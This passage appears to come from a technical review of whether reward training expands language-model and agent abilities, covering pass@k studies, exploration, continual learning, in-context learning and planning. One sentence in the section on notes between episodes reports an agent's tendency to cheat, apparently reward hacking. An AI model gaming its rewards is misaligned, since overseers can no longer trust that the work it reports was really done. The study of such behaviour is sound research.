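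Their other evidence is out of date. They asked 2024 models to write simple programs in two deliberately obscure programming languages, with the rules and examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in one language and 29% in the other. The best model, OpenAI's o1, sorted five elements correctly only 1% of the time. Models trained first on human text have since become much better at handling unfamiliar rules, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show.

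### New abilities or better odds?

If training starts from a capable model, reward could teach it to solve problems that were beyond it, or it could make the model succeed more often at problems it already solved now and then. An ordinary success rate can't distinguish these. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, the chance is

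pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

Suppose a base model, the model before reward training, has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given try. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in one try, has risen from 5% to 60%. But its pass@100, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 tries, has fallen from 99.4% to 60%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

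*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. The study compared base and reward-trained versions of Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

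Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Their claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models is less well supported. It rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, which they tested on two problems.

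Six training algorithms gave almost the same results, which fits Yao's low ranking of algorithms. For all six, the trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. In contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that calls the dispute unresolved, describes a more theoretical argument for the same conclusion. The argument is that reward training can't extend what the model can solve, because it never introduces tokens from outside the base model's distribution. But a language model gives every token some probability, so nothing is strictly outside its distribution. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network also gave every legal move some probability, but that didn't mean it already knew how to play Go. A base model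 should count as able to solve a problem only if it finds a solution within a practical number of attempts.

### Would longer training help?

Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and reported that it solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the result is better evidence about long training than about raw pretrained models.

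Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, explain how both sides could be right. On average, training pushes a token's score up or down in proportion to

π(v) × [A(v) − Σ π(u)A(u)]

The policy gradient for a token's logit is the token's current probability π(v) multiplied by the difference between its advantage A(v) and the average advantage over all tokens u. A rare token therefore gets only a tiny update, even if its advantage is large.

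Suppose a common token with probability 0.6 earns a reward of 0.8 on average, a bad token with probability 0.399 earns 0, and a rare one with probability 0.001 earns 1. The average reward is 0.481. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, the common token gets a push of 0.6 × 0.319 = 0.19 and the rare one gets 0.001 × 0.519 = 0.0005. So the common token, though only second best, gains most of the probability at first, and the range of solutions narrows. Once the bad token has almost disappeared, the average reward is slightly above 0.8. The common token is now below average, so it starts to lose probability to the rare one. This shift happens only if the model samples the rare token, which it may not do in a real training run.

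### What the 2026 experiments found

For short mathematical answers, most of the new evidence supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but much more of the gain came from formatting answers correctly.

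Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a trained model's skill depends on a few choices. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters answer 120 competition problems, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its success rate to 13.2%.

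The base model evidently had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed. But the trained model chose about 250 tokens in an average answer (4% of 6,217), so it contributed more than the percentage suggests. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, which suggests that reward training had removed some useful variety.

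Shen and colleagues used chess puzzles, where they could see the probability a model gave to every move. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) barely changed.

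Whether such a move counts as new depends on how many of them a solution needs. A move with a probability of 4% has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, so by pass@64 the model could already find it. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of solving it is 0.04³, or 1 in 15,625, per attempt and only 0.4% over 64 attempts. Training that makes each move likely would then produce a solution that the base model almost never finds, even though the base model could already make each move.

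Experiments on combining skills fit this picture. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes models trained only on problems with three operations in a row, then tested on unseen combinations of two to eight. Reward training beat supervised training alone by about 40 percentage points on average. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model must learn the basic skills first. A small Llama model that had already learned them reached 37% on unfamiliar combinations after reward training, compared with 10% for a model that had learned from worked examples of combined problems.

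*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found similar reuse in a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models went on to solve problems with more numbers and with unfamiliar structures. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) shows a limit to this reuse in models that learned to write programs simulating moving objects. When a problem required merging separately learned features, such as a rotating box and a moving one, the models passed all the tests in 60–70% of cases. Their success stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion.

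A teacher can help where reward alone gives no signal. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models up to 256 attempts per problem to find which problems were at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these problems, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with GRPO. With this help, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5.

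### Agents gain most from recovering

Agents could gain more from reward training than models that answer in one go, because what an agent finds out at one step can determine what it should do next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) extended pass@k to pass@(k, T), where T is the number of rounds of interaction allowed per attempt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to search for information, using either expert demonstrations or reward on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each type the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where search was available.

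| Type of problem | Base model | Demonstrations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training extends what agents can do. In the last row, however, the agent could solve five new problems after reward training and could no longer solve one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with demonstrations is more convincing, because nine problems in that row were solvable only after reward training and one only after demonstrations. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

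In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. They tested four tasks, including programming over several turns and FrozenLake, a small game about crossing ice without falling into holes. The advantage shrank and sometimes reversed when the agents were allowed few turns.

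To find out why, they put the base and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose the better action in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the FrozenLake ones. After a planted mistake, these figures rose to 67% and 66%. From those same positions, it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Reward training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, which takes extra turns. Recovery is useful when a program can be run again, but much less useful when the first mistake can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

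### How language models explore

An agent can learn only from successes it comes across, so how it looks for them also matters. The classic test is a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where a player must decide when to stop trying new machines and stick with the best one so far. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues described such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and summarized the results so far. With other combinations of model and prompt, the models often settled on one machine too early. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues (2025) found that small models could describe a sensible strategy and still fail to follow it. Training the models on their own reasoning, with rewards, made them explore more.

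DQN explored by pressing random buttons. The equivalent for a language model is to raise the temperature setting, which makes less probable tokens more likely. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) show why this works badly for agents. One of their agents had to save a note on a phone as a .txt file, which meant opening a menu beside the file name. In 16 samples, the agent kept tapping slightly different points on the file name itself, all with the same effect.

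Their method has the model write a short strategy before each action. It samples the strategy at a higher temperature than the action, so the samples differ mainly in what the agent tries to do. During training, the model also sees some strategies that failed earlier, with an instruction to criticize them and propose something else. In the phone task, this led some of the samples to the menu.

The clearest test used 606 hard programming problems. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 69% of them at least once in 2,048 attempts. Ordinary GRPO solved 64% on a single attempt and couldn't exceed the base model's 69%. This result makes the gains Zhai and Zhu report look less general, since a base model given thousands of attempts may find many of the solutions it misses in 64 attempts. With strategy-guided exploration, the single-attempt rate reached 73%, so the agent had learned to solve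 problems that the base model missed in all 2,048 attempts.

On new programming problems, the trained agent succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 22.0% after ordinary GRPO and 13.5% before training. The comparison with 2,048 separate attempts is slightly unequal because only the strategy method can learn from earlier failures, but that ability is also the reason to train an agent at all. The method still depends on the prior. When Szot and colleagues tried it on a 600-million-parameter model, success stayed close to zero.

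## Does the agent keep learning while it works?

Reward training changes a model's weights before anyone uses it. After release the weights normally stay fixed, so a coding agent that has repaired a thousand programs has the same weights as when it started. This is not necessarily a break with reinforcement learning, even though its agents are supposed to learn as they act. The field has long had two ideals, an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs and an agent that stops once it has found a solution.

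Abel and colleagues criticize three dogmas of reinforcement learning, one of which is that learning means finding a final solution. This view comes naturally with the MDP, because every MDP has at least one best policy that never needs to change, and an agent that has found it has nothing more to learn. They would rather treat learning as endless adaptation, though they admit that researchers would then need new ways to measure progress.

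Most of the famous systems from before 2020 learned first and performed afterwards. TD-Gammon and AlphaZero practised against themselves, then played their matches with fixed weights. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, but its network didn't change during the matches in which it beat OG. The pole-balancer of 1983 learned as it acted, though only in experiments of about 100 trials. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton insists that "all learning is continual" and that people only recently began to think otherwise, but his own field's best-known results suggest that people have long treated learning and performing as separate stages.

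Having no further learning after training did less harm in Go than it does in coding, because the rules of Go don't change, while a coding agent keeps meeting programs written after its training ended.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data is running out as a source of progress. They describe four changes that learning from experience would bring.

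Agents would have long, continuous streams of experience instead of short episodes. A chatbot answers a question and usually carries little over to the next conversation. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet for months and adjust its advice to long-term trends. It might recommend something with no immediate benefit, or even a short-term drawback, because it helps in the long run.

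Agents' actions and observations would be grounded, meaning they would act on the world directly as well as exchange text with people. For example, they would run code, operate a computer through its screen or control a telescope. The OSWorld results show that this part has largely come true, at least for computers.

Rewards would also be grounded, meaning that they would measure the consequences of the agent's actions. Someone who eats a cake and reports on the taste is measuring a consequence, while an expert who rates the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake. Silver and Sutton think prejudged rewards limit an agent to discoveries the rater can appreciate. To let users control grounded rewards, they suggest a neural network that combines signals such as heart rate or exam results according to what the user asked for, and that changes when the user is dissatisfied. Tests that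 a program must pass already work as grounded rewards.

Finally, agents would reason about their experience, and not only in human terms. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments, and an agent would have to do the same, perhaps using a learned model that predicts the results of its actions.

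Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn a great deal from experience it creates, but much weaker evidence for streams, because a proof attempt is a short episode with an exact check at the end.

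*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, agrees that agents need to learn from what happens after training, but objects that an account centred on reward leaves out learning from other people through language. Silver and Sutton partly allow for this by counting human interaction as part of an agent's experience. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, told Sequoia Capital that pretraining is fine and that his only big disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

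### A world too big to learn in advance

Javed and Sutton use the big world hypothesis to argue that an agent should never stop learning. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) describes it as the idea that in many tasks an agent is several orders of magnitude smaller than its world. Such an agent can't represent the best policy, so it must rely on approximations and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

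A small example shows why this helps. Suppose an agent predicts the temperature each day but can store only one number. It spends 100 days in a place where it is always 10 degrees, then 100 days in one where it is always 30, and keeps alternating between the two. A fixed prediction of 20 is wrong by 10 degrees every day, and no other fixed number does better on average. An agent that moves its prediction halfway to the actual temperature each day is wrong by 20 degrees after a switch, then 10, then 5, and so on. Its average error over the 100 days after a switch is 0.4 degrees.

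Bigger computers may not remove the problem. Javed and Sutton argue, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in more detail, which gives it more to learn. Javed adds that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't fully model each other. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) turns the hypothesis into a formal problem, on which deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting.

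*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. If that is right, an agent trained on a wide enough range of simulated worlds should cope with the real world without further learning.

Neither hypothesis establishes whether new information has to go into the weights. An agent clearly has to take in new facts, because its model can't have been trained on what the user decided this morning. But an agent in the temperature example could also do well with fixed weights if it could read yesterday's temperature. The big world hypothesis is therefore a good argument that agents should adapt, but a weaker argument that they should do so by changing their weights.

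### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Developers can't simply leave training switched on. Learning something new can damage what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested the second danger. They paired up the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. A network learned one task after another, with 1,200 training images for each. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. They also used PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk.

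| Test | Standard training | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet classes | Up to 88% correct on early tasks, but close to or below a simple linear network by the 2,000th | No lasting decline |
| CIFAR-100, adding five image classes at a time | 5% less accurate at 100 classes than a network retrained from scratch | No loss |
| Walking, with floor friction changing every 2 million steps | Worse and worse after the first change | Little or no loss |
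| Walking, with constant friction | Improved for 3 million steps, then collapsed; failed every episode after 20 million | Kept improving for 50 million steps |

The last row is the most striking because the environment stayed the same. The robot's own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from, which was enough to produce the result.

Inside the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to almost anything, and others had become near copies of each other. Continual backpropagation repairs this by replacing a few of the least useful units. It keeps a running score u for each unit:

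u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and each w is the weight on one of its outgoing connections, so a unit scores low if it has little effect on the next layer. Periodically, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit can't disturb the network until it has learned something. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced a unit about once every 200 updates.

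The problem therefore isn't built into neural networks. An older and simpler remedy, a penalty on large weights, also preserved plasticity in the ImageNet test for at least 5,000 tasks. The walking robot was trained with both remedies. It is less certain whether large language models have the same problem. Dohare and colleagues used much smaller networks because repeating such experiments on a language model would have cost too much. In a test with scrambled images of digits, their bigger networks lost less plasticity than the small ones but still lost some.

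### What Oak Lab proposes

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab wants its algorithms to learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

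One of Sutton's two main ingredients is continual backpropagation, or something like it. The other is a separate learning rate for every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ

The gradient gᵢ shows how a change in weight i would affect the error on the latest example. With a shared learning rate of 0.1, two weights with a gradient of 1 both move by 0.1. If one of them instead has a rate of 0.0001, it hardly moves, which preserves whatever it encodes. The system has to learn these rates too. *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS) says it would do this by checking them against new data as it arrives. Javed thinks developers couldn't add this method to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

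Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". The plasticity experiments don't show this. In the CIFAR-100 test, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not interfere. The 20-watt power target is also a long way off. Javed concedes that just storing a trillion parameters in today's memory would probably take more than that. Sutton argues that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it should improve a hundredfold in ten years, so to reach 20 watts by then, the design would need to run on 2,000 watts now.

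### Learning with fixed weights

In the interview, Sutton complains that in language models "the weights never change". But a footnote in his essay with Silver defines reinforcement learning as adapting behaviour from experience by any means, including "in-context based on feedback from the environment". By that definition, an agent that reads an error message and tries something else has learned from it.

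Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning when a network with fixed weights improves over repeated attempts. *TR-ICRL* (2026) writes the policy as

π(aₜ | sₜ, Cₜ)

where the context Cₜ usually holds the history so far. As Cₜ grows, the agent's behaviour can change even though π stays the same.

*TR-ICRL* traces the idea to two earlier systems. RL², from 2016, trained a network with an internal memory on many related tasks. The network kept its memory through several episodes of the same task, and its training objective was the total reward over all of them. Training therefore rewarded exploring in the early episodes and using the findings later. On a new row of slot machines, for example, the trained network could try several machines and settle on a good one without any change to its weights.

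Algorithm Distillation, from 2022, recorded ordinary reinforcement learning agents as they learned. It then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from the long record before it. Because the agents did better in later episodes, the transformer had to learn to predict improvement. On a new task, the transformer improved from episode to episode even though its weights were fixed.

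Ordinary language models don't get this training, but they may pick up a similar ability from text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that a model whose prompt lists its past attempts and their scores can maximize the score "just like a reinforcement learning algorithm".

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this claim by giving models false scores. A model with 9 billion parameters worked repeatedly on programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments. After each attempt, the researchers added a record of it and its score to the context. The model improved, and did clearly better than in separate attempts without a memory. But it improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts got the highest ones. Using random scores or no scores also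 made little difference.

They then gave six models the same five earlier attempts at each programming problem and changed only the scores. In just 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did better with true scores than with random scores, reversed scores or no memory of the attempts. In 133, the memory helped, but true scores didn't beat both random and reversed ones. In the other 213, the memory didn't help. These counts somewhat understate the effect of scores, because the 133 include ties, and true scores couldn't help on problems that the model solved every time.

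A further experiment suggests what the 9-billion-parameter model was doing instead. Kwon and colleagues measured how often its new program had the same structure as one of ten earlier attempts:

| What the model saw | New programs matching an earlier attempt |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| The problem and ten attempts, without scores | 34.3% |
| The same, with true scores | 30.5% |
| The same, with every score set to zero | About 27% |
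| True scores and an instruction to try something different | About 30% |
| A written summary of what had gone wrong | About 12% |

The model became more likely to repeat an attempt after seeing it, even if the attempt had failed. A low score reduced this tendency only slightly. An attempt's position in the list had more influence. Moving the best attempt to the end raised the model's rate of copying it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

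This is good evidence that a list of scored attempts doesn't make a small language model a reinforcement learner. The prompts may have worsened the results, because they asked for only a program or a single action, which left some models little chance to think about the scores. But three of the six models, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did reason before answering, and true scores rarely helped them either. Kwon and colleagues didn't test any model known to have more than 100 billion parameters.

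Larger models can clearly learn something while they work. GPT-6 Astra completed almost all of ARC-AGI-3, which it couldn't have done without discovering the rules of unfamiliar games as it played. In those games the player sees what each action does, which is much more informative than one number at the end of an attempt. Developers can also train for the missing skill. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) follows RL² in training language models across several episodes, so that they earn more reward when they use earlier attempts well.

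### Notes between episodes

A context normally ends with its task. To carry experience further, the harness can save it and load it into the context of a later episode. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as

Cₜ = φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

Each τ is the record of an earlier attempt and r is its reward. The function φ determines what the agent keeps, which may be the whole record or only a sentence about it.

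Whole records of past attempts quickly become too long. Zhang's survey cites 131,000 tokens per attempt for software repair, so ten records would take up 1.3 million tokens before the new attempt began. Models also tend to copy the records, which helped surprisingly little on ScienceWorld. With ten records from its own earlier run on the same task, the model scored −42.2 on average, barely better than the −43.0 it scored with records from a different task. With ten independent attempts at the same task, it scored −32.5. The records from its own run were probably less useful because each attempt had imitated the ones before it.

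Summaries avoid much of this. In the programming test, models given summaries copied less than a model with no memory, although Kwon and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting programs were better. A summary can also leave out too much. In Vaid's experiments, notes passed on little of an agent's tendency to cheat, which was welcome, but useful habits could be lost in the same way.

*TextualRL* (2026) trains an agent's instructions instead of its weights. It has the agent attempt a task several times and compares the attempts, much as GRPO does. It then proposes edits to the instructions, reviews each edit against evidence from other tasks, including cases that gave no reason for a change, and tests the surviving edits on separate validation tasks. With five different models, the method had the highest average score over six benchmarks. This suggests that checked notes work better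 than notes the agent just accumulates. With this method, though, the agent again learns in a separate phase, as it does when its weights are trained.

### Updating the weights in use

Some companies do change a model's weights in response to its use. Compared with notes and context, these updates are slower and reach more people:

| What changes | How often | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Every turn | The current task |
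| Saved notes | When the agent or harness writes them | Later tasks that load them |
| Weights, using many people's data | About once a week at one startup | Everyone who uses that model |
| Weights, using one agent's experience | Continually, as Oak Lab proposes | That agent |

Javed cites Cursor, a code editor company, as an example of continual learning. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of its Tab autocomplete model and then updates the model once on the whole batch. Using a large batch is safer because an update from a single example can damage what the model has already learned. But a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's preferences.

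Trajectory, a startup that sells this kind of updating to other companies, also works in batches. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* reports that the company updates its customers' models once a week, leaves them fixed in between, and hopes to move to daily updates. This is a much faster version of the old cycle of training and use. A week's delay may hardly matter for a sales assistant, but an agent's weights still don't change while it is in the middle of a repair.

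More frequent updates could run into a problem that Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. Their agents moved around a small grid, collecting objects and combining them in the right order to make a target object. The researchers varied how many floor plans and recipe structures the agents trained on, then switched to new ones and continued training.

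When the tasks changed once, agents that had practised on many different tasks began the new set at close to their old success rate, while the success rate of agents whose practice had varied little dropped sharply. Developers of language models rely on the same effect when they train on a wide range of tasks.

Over ten sets in a row, too much variety began to hurt performance. With 16 floor plans and 16 recipe structures in each set, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it barely moved, from 79% on the third set to 81% on the tenth. After the tenth set, the agents with the most variety did better on old tasks than on the ones they had just trained on. They succeeded on 93% of the first set, up from 77% when they had last practised it, so the network was able to learn the tasks.

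Seth and colleagues think the agents kept improving at what all the tasks had in common and stopped learning what was particular to each new set. Continual backpropagation did not help, so loss of plasticity is probably not the whole explanation. Practising old tasks again, using a larger network and switching to a transformer did not help either. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a simulated world of motors and moving shapes. Seth and colleagues tried these remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work, and all their networks were far smaller than the largest language models.

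## Does the agent predict its world and plan?

An agent with fixed weights can still improve its next move by working out where each possible move would lead. In reinforcement learning, this is called planning. It requires a model that predicts what would happen after each move, which the pole-balancer didn't have.

*The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) includes this model in a general design. Sutton looked for what psychology, economics, control theory, neuroscience and AI all assume about decision makers, and arrived at four components. Perception condenses everything the agent has seen and done into a summary of its situation. The reactive policy uses that summary to choose an action, and the value function estimates future reward. The transition model predicts which situation each action would lead to. Planning means trying out actions in the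 transition model without taking them, judging the results with the value function, and adjusting the policy accordingly.

| Component | What a language-model agent has in its place |
|---|---|
| Perception | The harness builds the context, and the network converts it into internal activity |
| Reactive policy | The probabilities of the next token, and so of the next command |
| Value function | Usually nothing, since GRPO trains without one, though the model can write an estimate of its chances |
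| Transition model | No separate part, only whatever the model can predict about the results of its actions |

Language-model agents fit Sutton's idea of perception only loosely. Sutton wants an agent to update its summary of the past using the previous summary and the latest observation, without going back over its history. A transformer draws on its whole context for every token it writes. A harness that replaces old turns with a short summary comes closer to Sutton's design.

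Sutton also explicitly leaves out language, along with anything else specific to our world. This makes sense for a model that should cover rats as well as robots, but language is the main thing a language-model agent starts with.

### Planning with a learned model

The classic example of planning with a learned model is Dyna, from 1990. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop that handles real and imagined experience in almost the same way:

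1. Decide whether the next step will be real or imagined.
2. If it is real, start from the current state. If it is imagined, pick a state.
3. Let the policy choose an action.
4. Get the next state and the reward, from the world for a real step and from the model for an imagined one.
5. After a real step, update the model with the result.
6. Correct the value of the starting state with the TD rule.
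7. Make the action more or less likely, depending on the TD error.
8. Go back to step 1.

In the three-cell corridor, one real walk left the value estimates at 0, 0 and 0.5. The agent now also knows what follows each cell. If it imagines leaving the last cell, then the middle one, then the first, the estimates become 0.152, 0.338 and 0.75. With enough imagined steps, they approach the true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 without another real walk.

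Sutton tested Dyna in a maze on a 6 × 9 grid. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, the agent usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, while the planning agent had already learned which way to move in much of the maze.

A learned model can also go out of date. In a second maze, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna based on Q-learning found the new route after about 800 steps, but the actor-critic version earned almost no more reward. In a third maze, a shortcut opened while the old route still worked. Only one version found it, because it added a bonus of ε√n to the reward for an action, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and ε is a small constant. An agent that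 relies on saved notes could have the same problem as the other versions, since it will notice when a noted method fails but not when a better one appears.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, did this on a much larger scale. AlphaZero had searched using the exact rules of each game, but MuZero learned its own model. The model predicted only what the search needed: the reward, the value of a position and the likely good moves. It didn't have to predict what the board or screen would look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also played Atari games, where AlphaZero's method had no rules to search with.

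A coding agent can often copy a project, try a change on the copy and see what happens, which is better than predicting the result with a learned model. AlphaZero could similarly use the rules of the game to work out the result of a move. A coding agent needs predictions mainly when trying a change is slow, expensive or impossible to undo.

### Options, tool calls and skills

Planning one small step at a time soon becomes unmanageable. Nobody plans a trip to the airport as a series of muscle movements. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) dealt with this through options, which are courses of action that last for several steps. An option has three parts:

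- I, the set of states in which it can start
- π, the policy it follows while it runs
- β(s), the probability that it stops on reaching state s

"Walk to the door" can start anywhere in the room, moves toward the door, and stops there with probability 1. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. If option o runs for k steps, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(Sₜ₊ₖ, o′)]

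An agent can plan with options as if they were single steps if it can predict where each one will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will bring.

Language-model agents also have ways to do many things with one decision, but these match options only in part:

| | When it can start | What chooses the steps | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | In any state in I | Its own policy π | The rule β |
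| Tool call | Whenever the harness offers the tool | A fixed program | The program finishes or runs out of time |
| Sub-agent | Whenever the harness allows one | The model, with new instructions and its own context | The sub-agent's own decision, or a limit set by the harness |
| Saved skill, as written advice | When the agent judges that it applies | The main agent, which may depart from it | Nothing except the agent's judgment |

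A tool call is usually closer to an ordinary action that takes a while, because the agent makes no decisions during it. Running a skill saved as a script is also a tool call. A skill written as text instructions only changes the context, which changes the probabilities of later actions.

The sub-agent is the closest match to an option, since it follows its own policy until it stops. But each new instruction creates a different option. Sub-agents can also run in parallel, while in the basic theory an agent runs one option at a time. The main agent normally sees only the sub-agent's final report, whereas an agent that has finished an option still has everything it observed during it.

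None of the three comes with a learned prediction of where it will end and how much reward it will lose on the way. Such predictions are the "knowledge" in OaK ("options and knowledge"), Sutton's design and the basis of Oak Lab's work. Sutton had already extended the common model in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* by giving the agent several policies, each with its own value function. OaK adds a way for the agent to invent new policies. The agent picks a feature of its situation that might be worth bringing about, such as an open door, and sets itself the task of reaching it without giving up too much reward. It learns an option for that task and a model of the option's results, then plans with the model. The agent keeps the features that turn out to help and replaces the rest.

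A language-model agent can divide a job into subtasks because people have written down many examples of this. OaK would have to discover useful subtasks from experience alone. That could help where no human examples exist, but OaK is still a design, so nobody can compare the two yet.

### Why would an agent stop to think?

*The Second Half* asks why adding thoughts to an agent's possible actions doesn't make it choose worse, even though adding empty boxes to a choice of boxes would. The comparison isn't exact, because picking an empty box uses up the only try, while a useless thought only takes time.

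Hanna and Corrado (2025) formalize this in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, where "model-free" means that the agent learns without a transition model. Their "thought MDP" adds a thought state τ to the ordinary state s. At each step the agent either acts, which can change s and bring a reward, or thinks, which changes only τ. They assume that a given thought always has the same effect in the same situation, that some positive reward is always within reach, and that rewards are never negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent might keep thinking just to put off a penalty.

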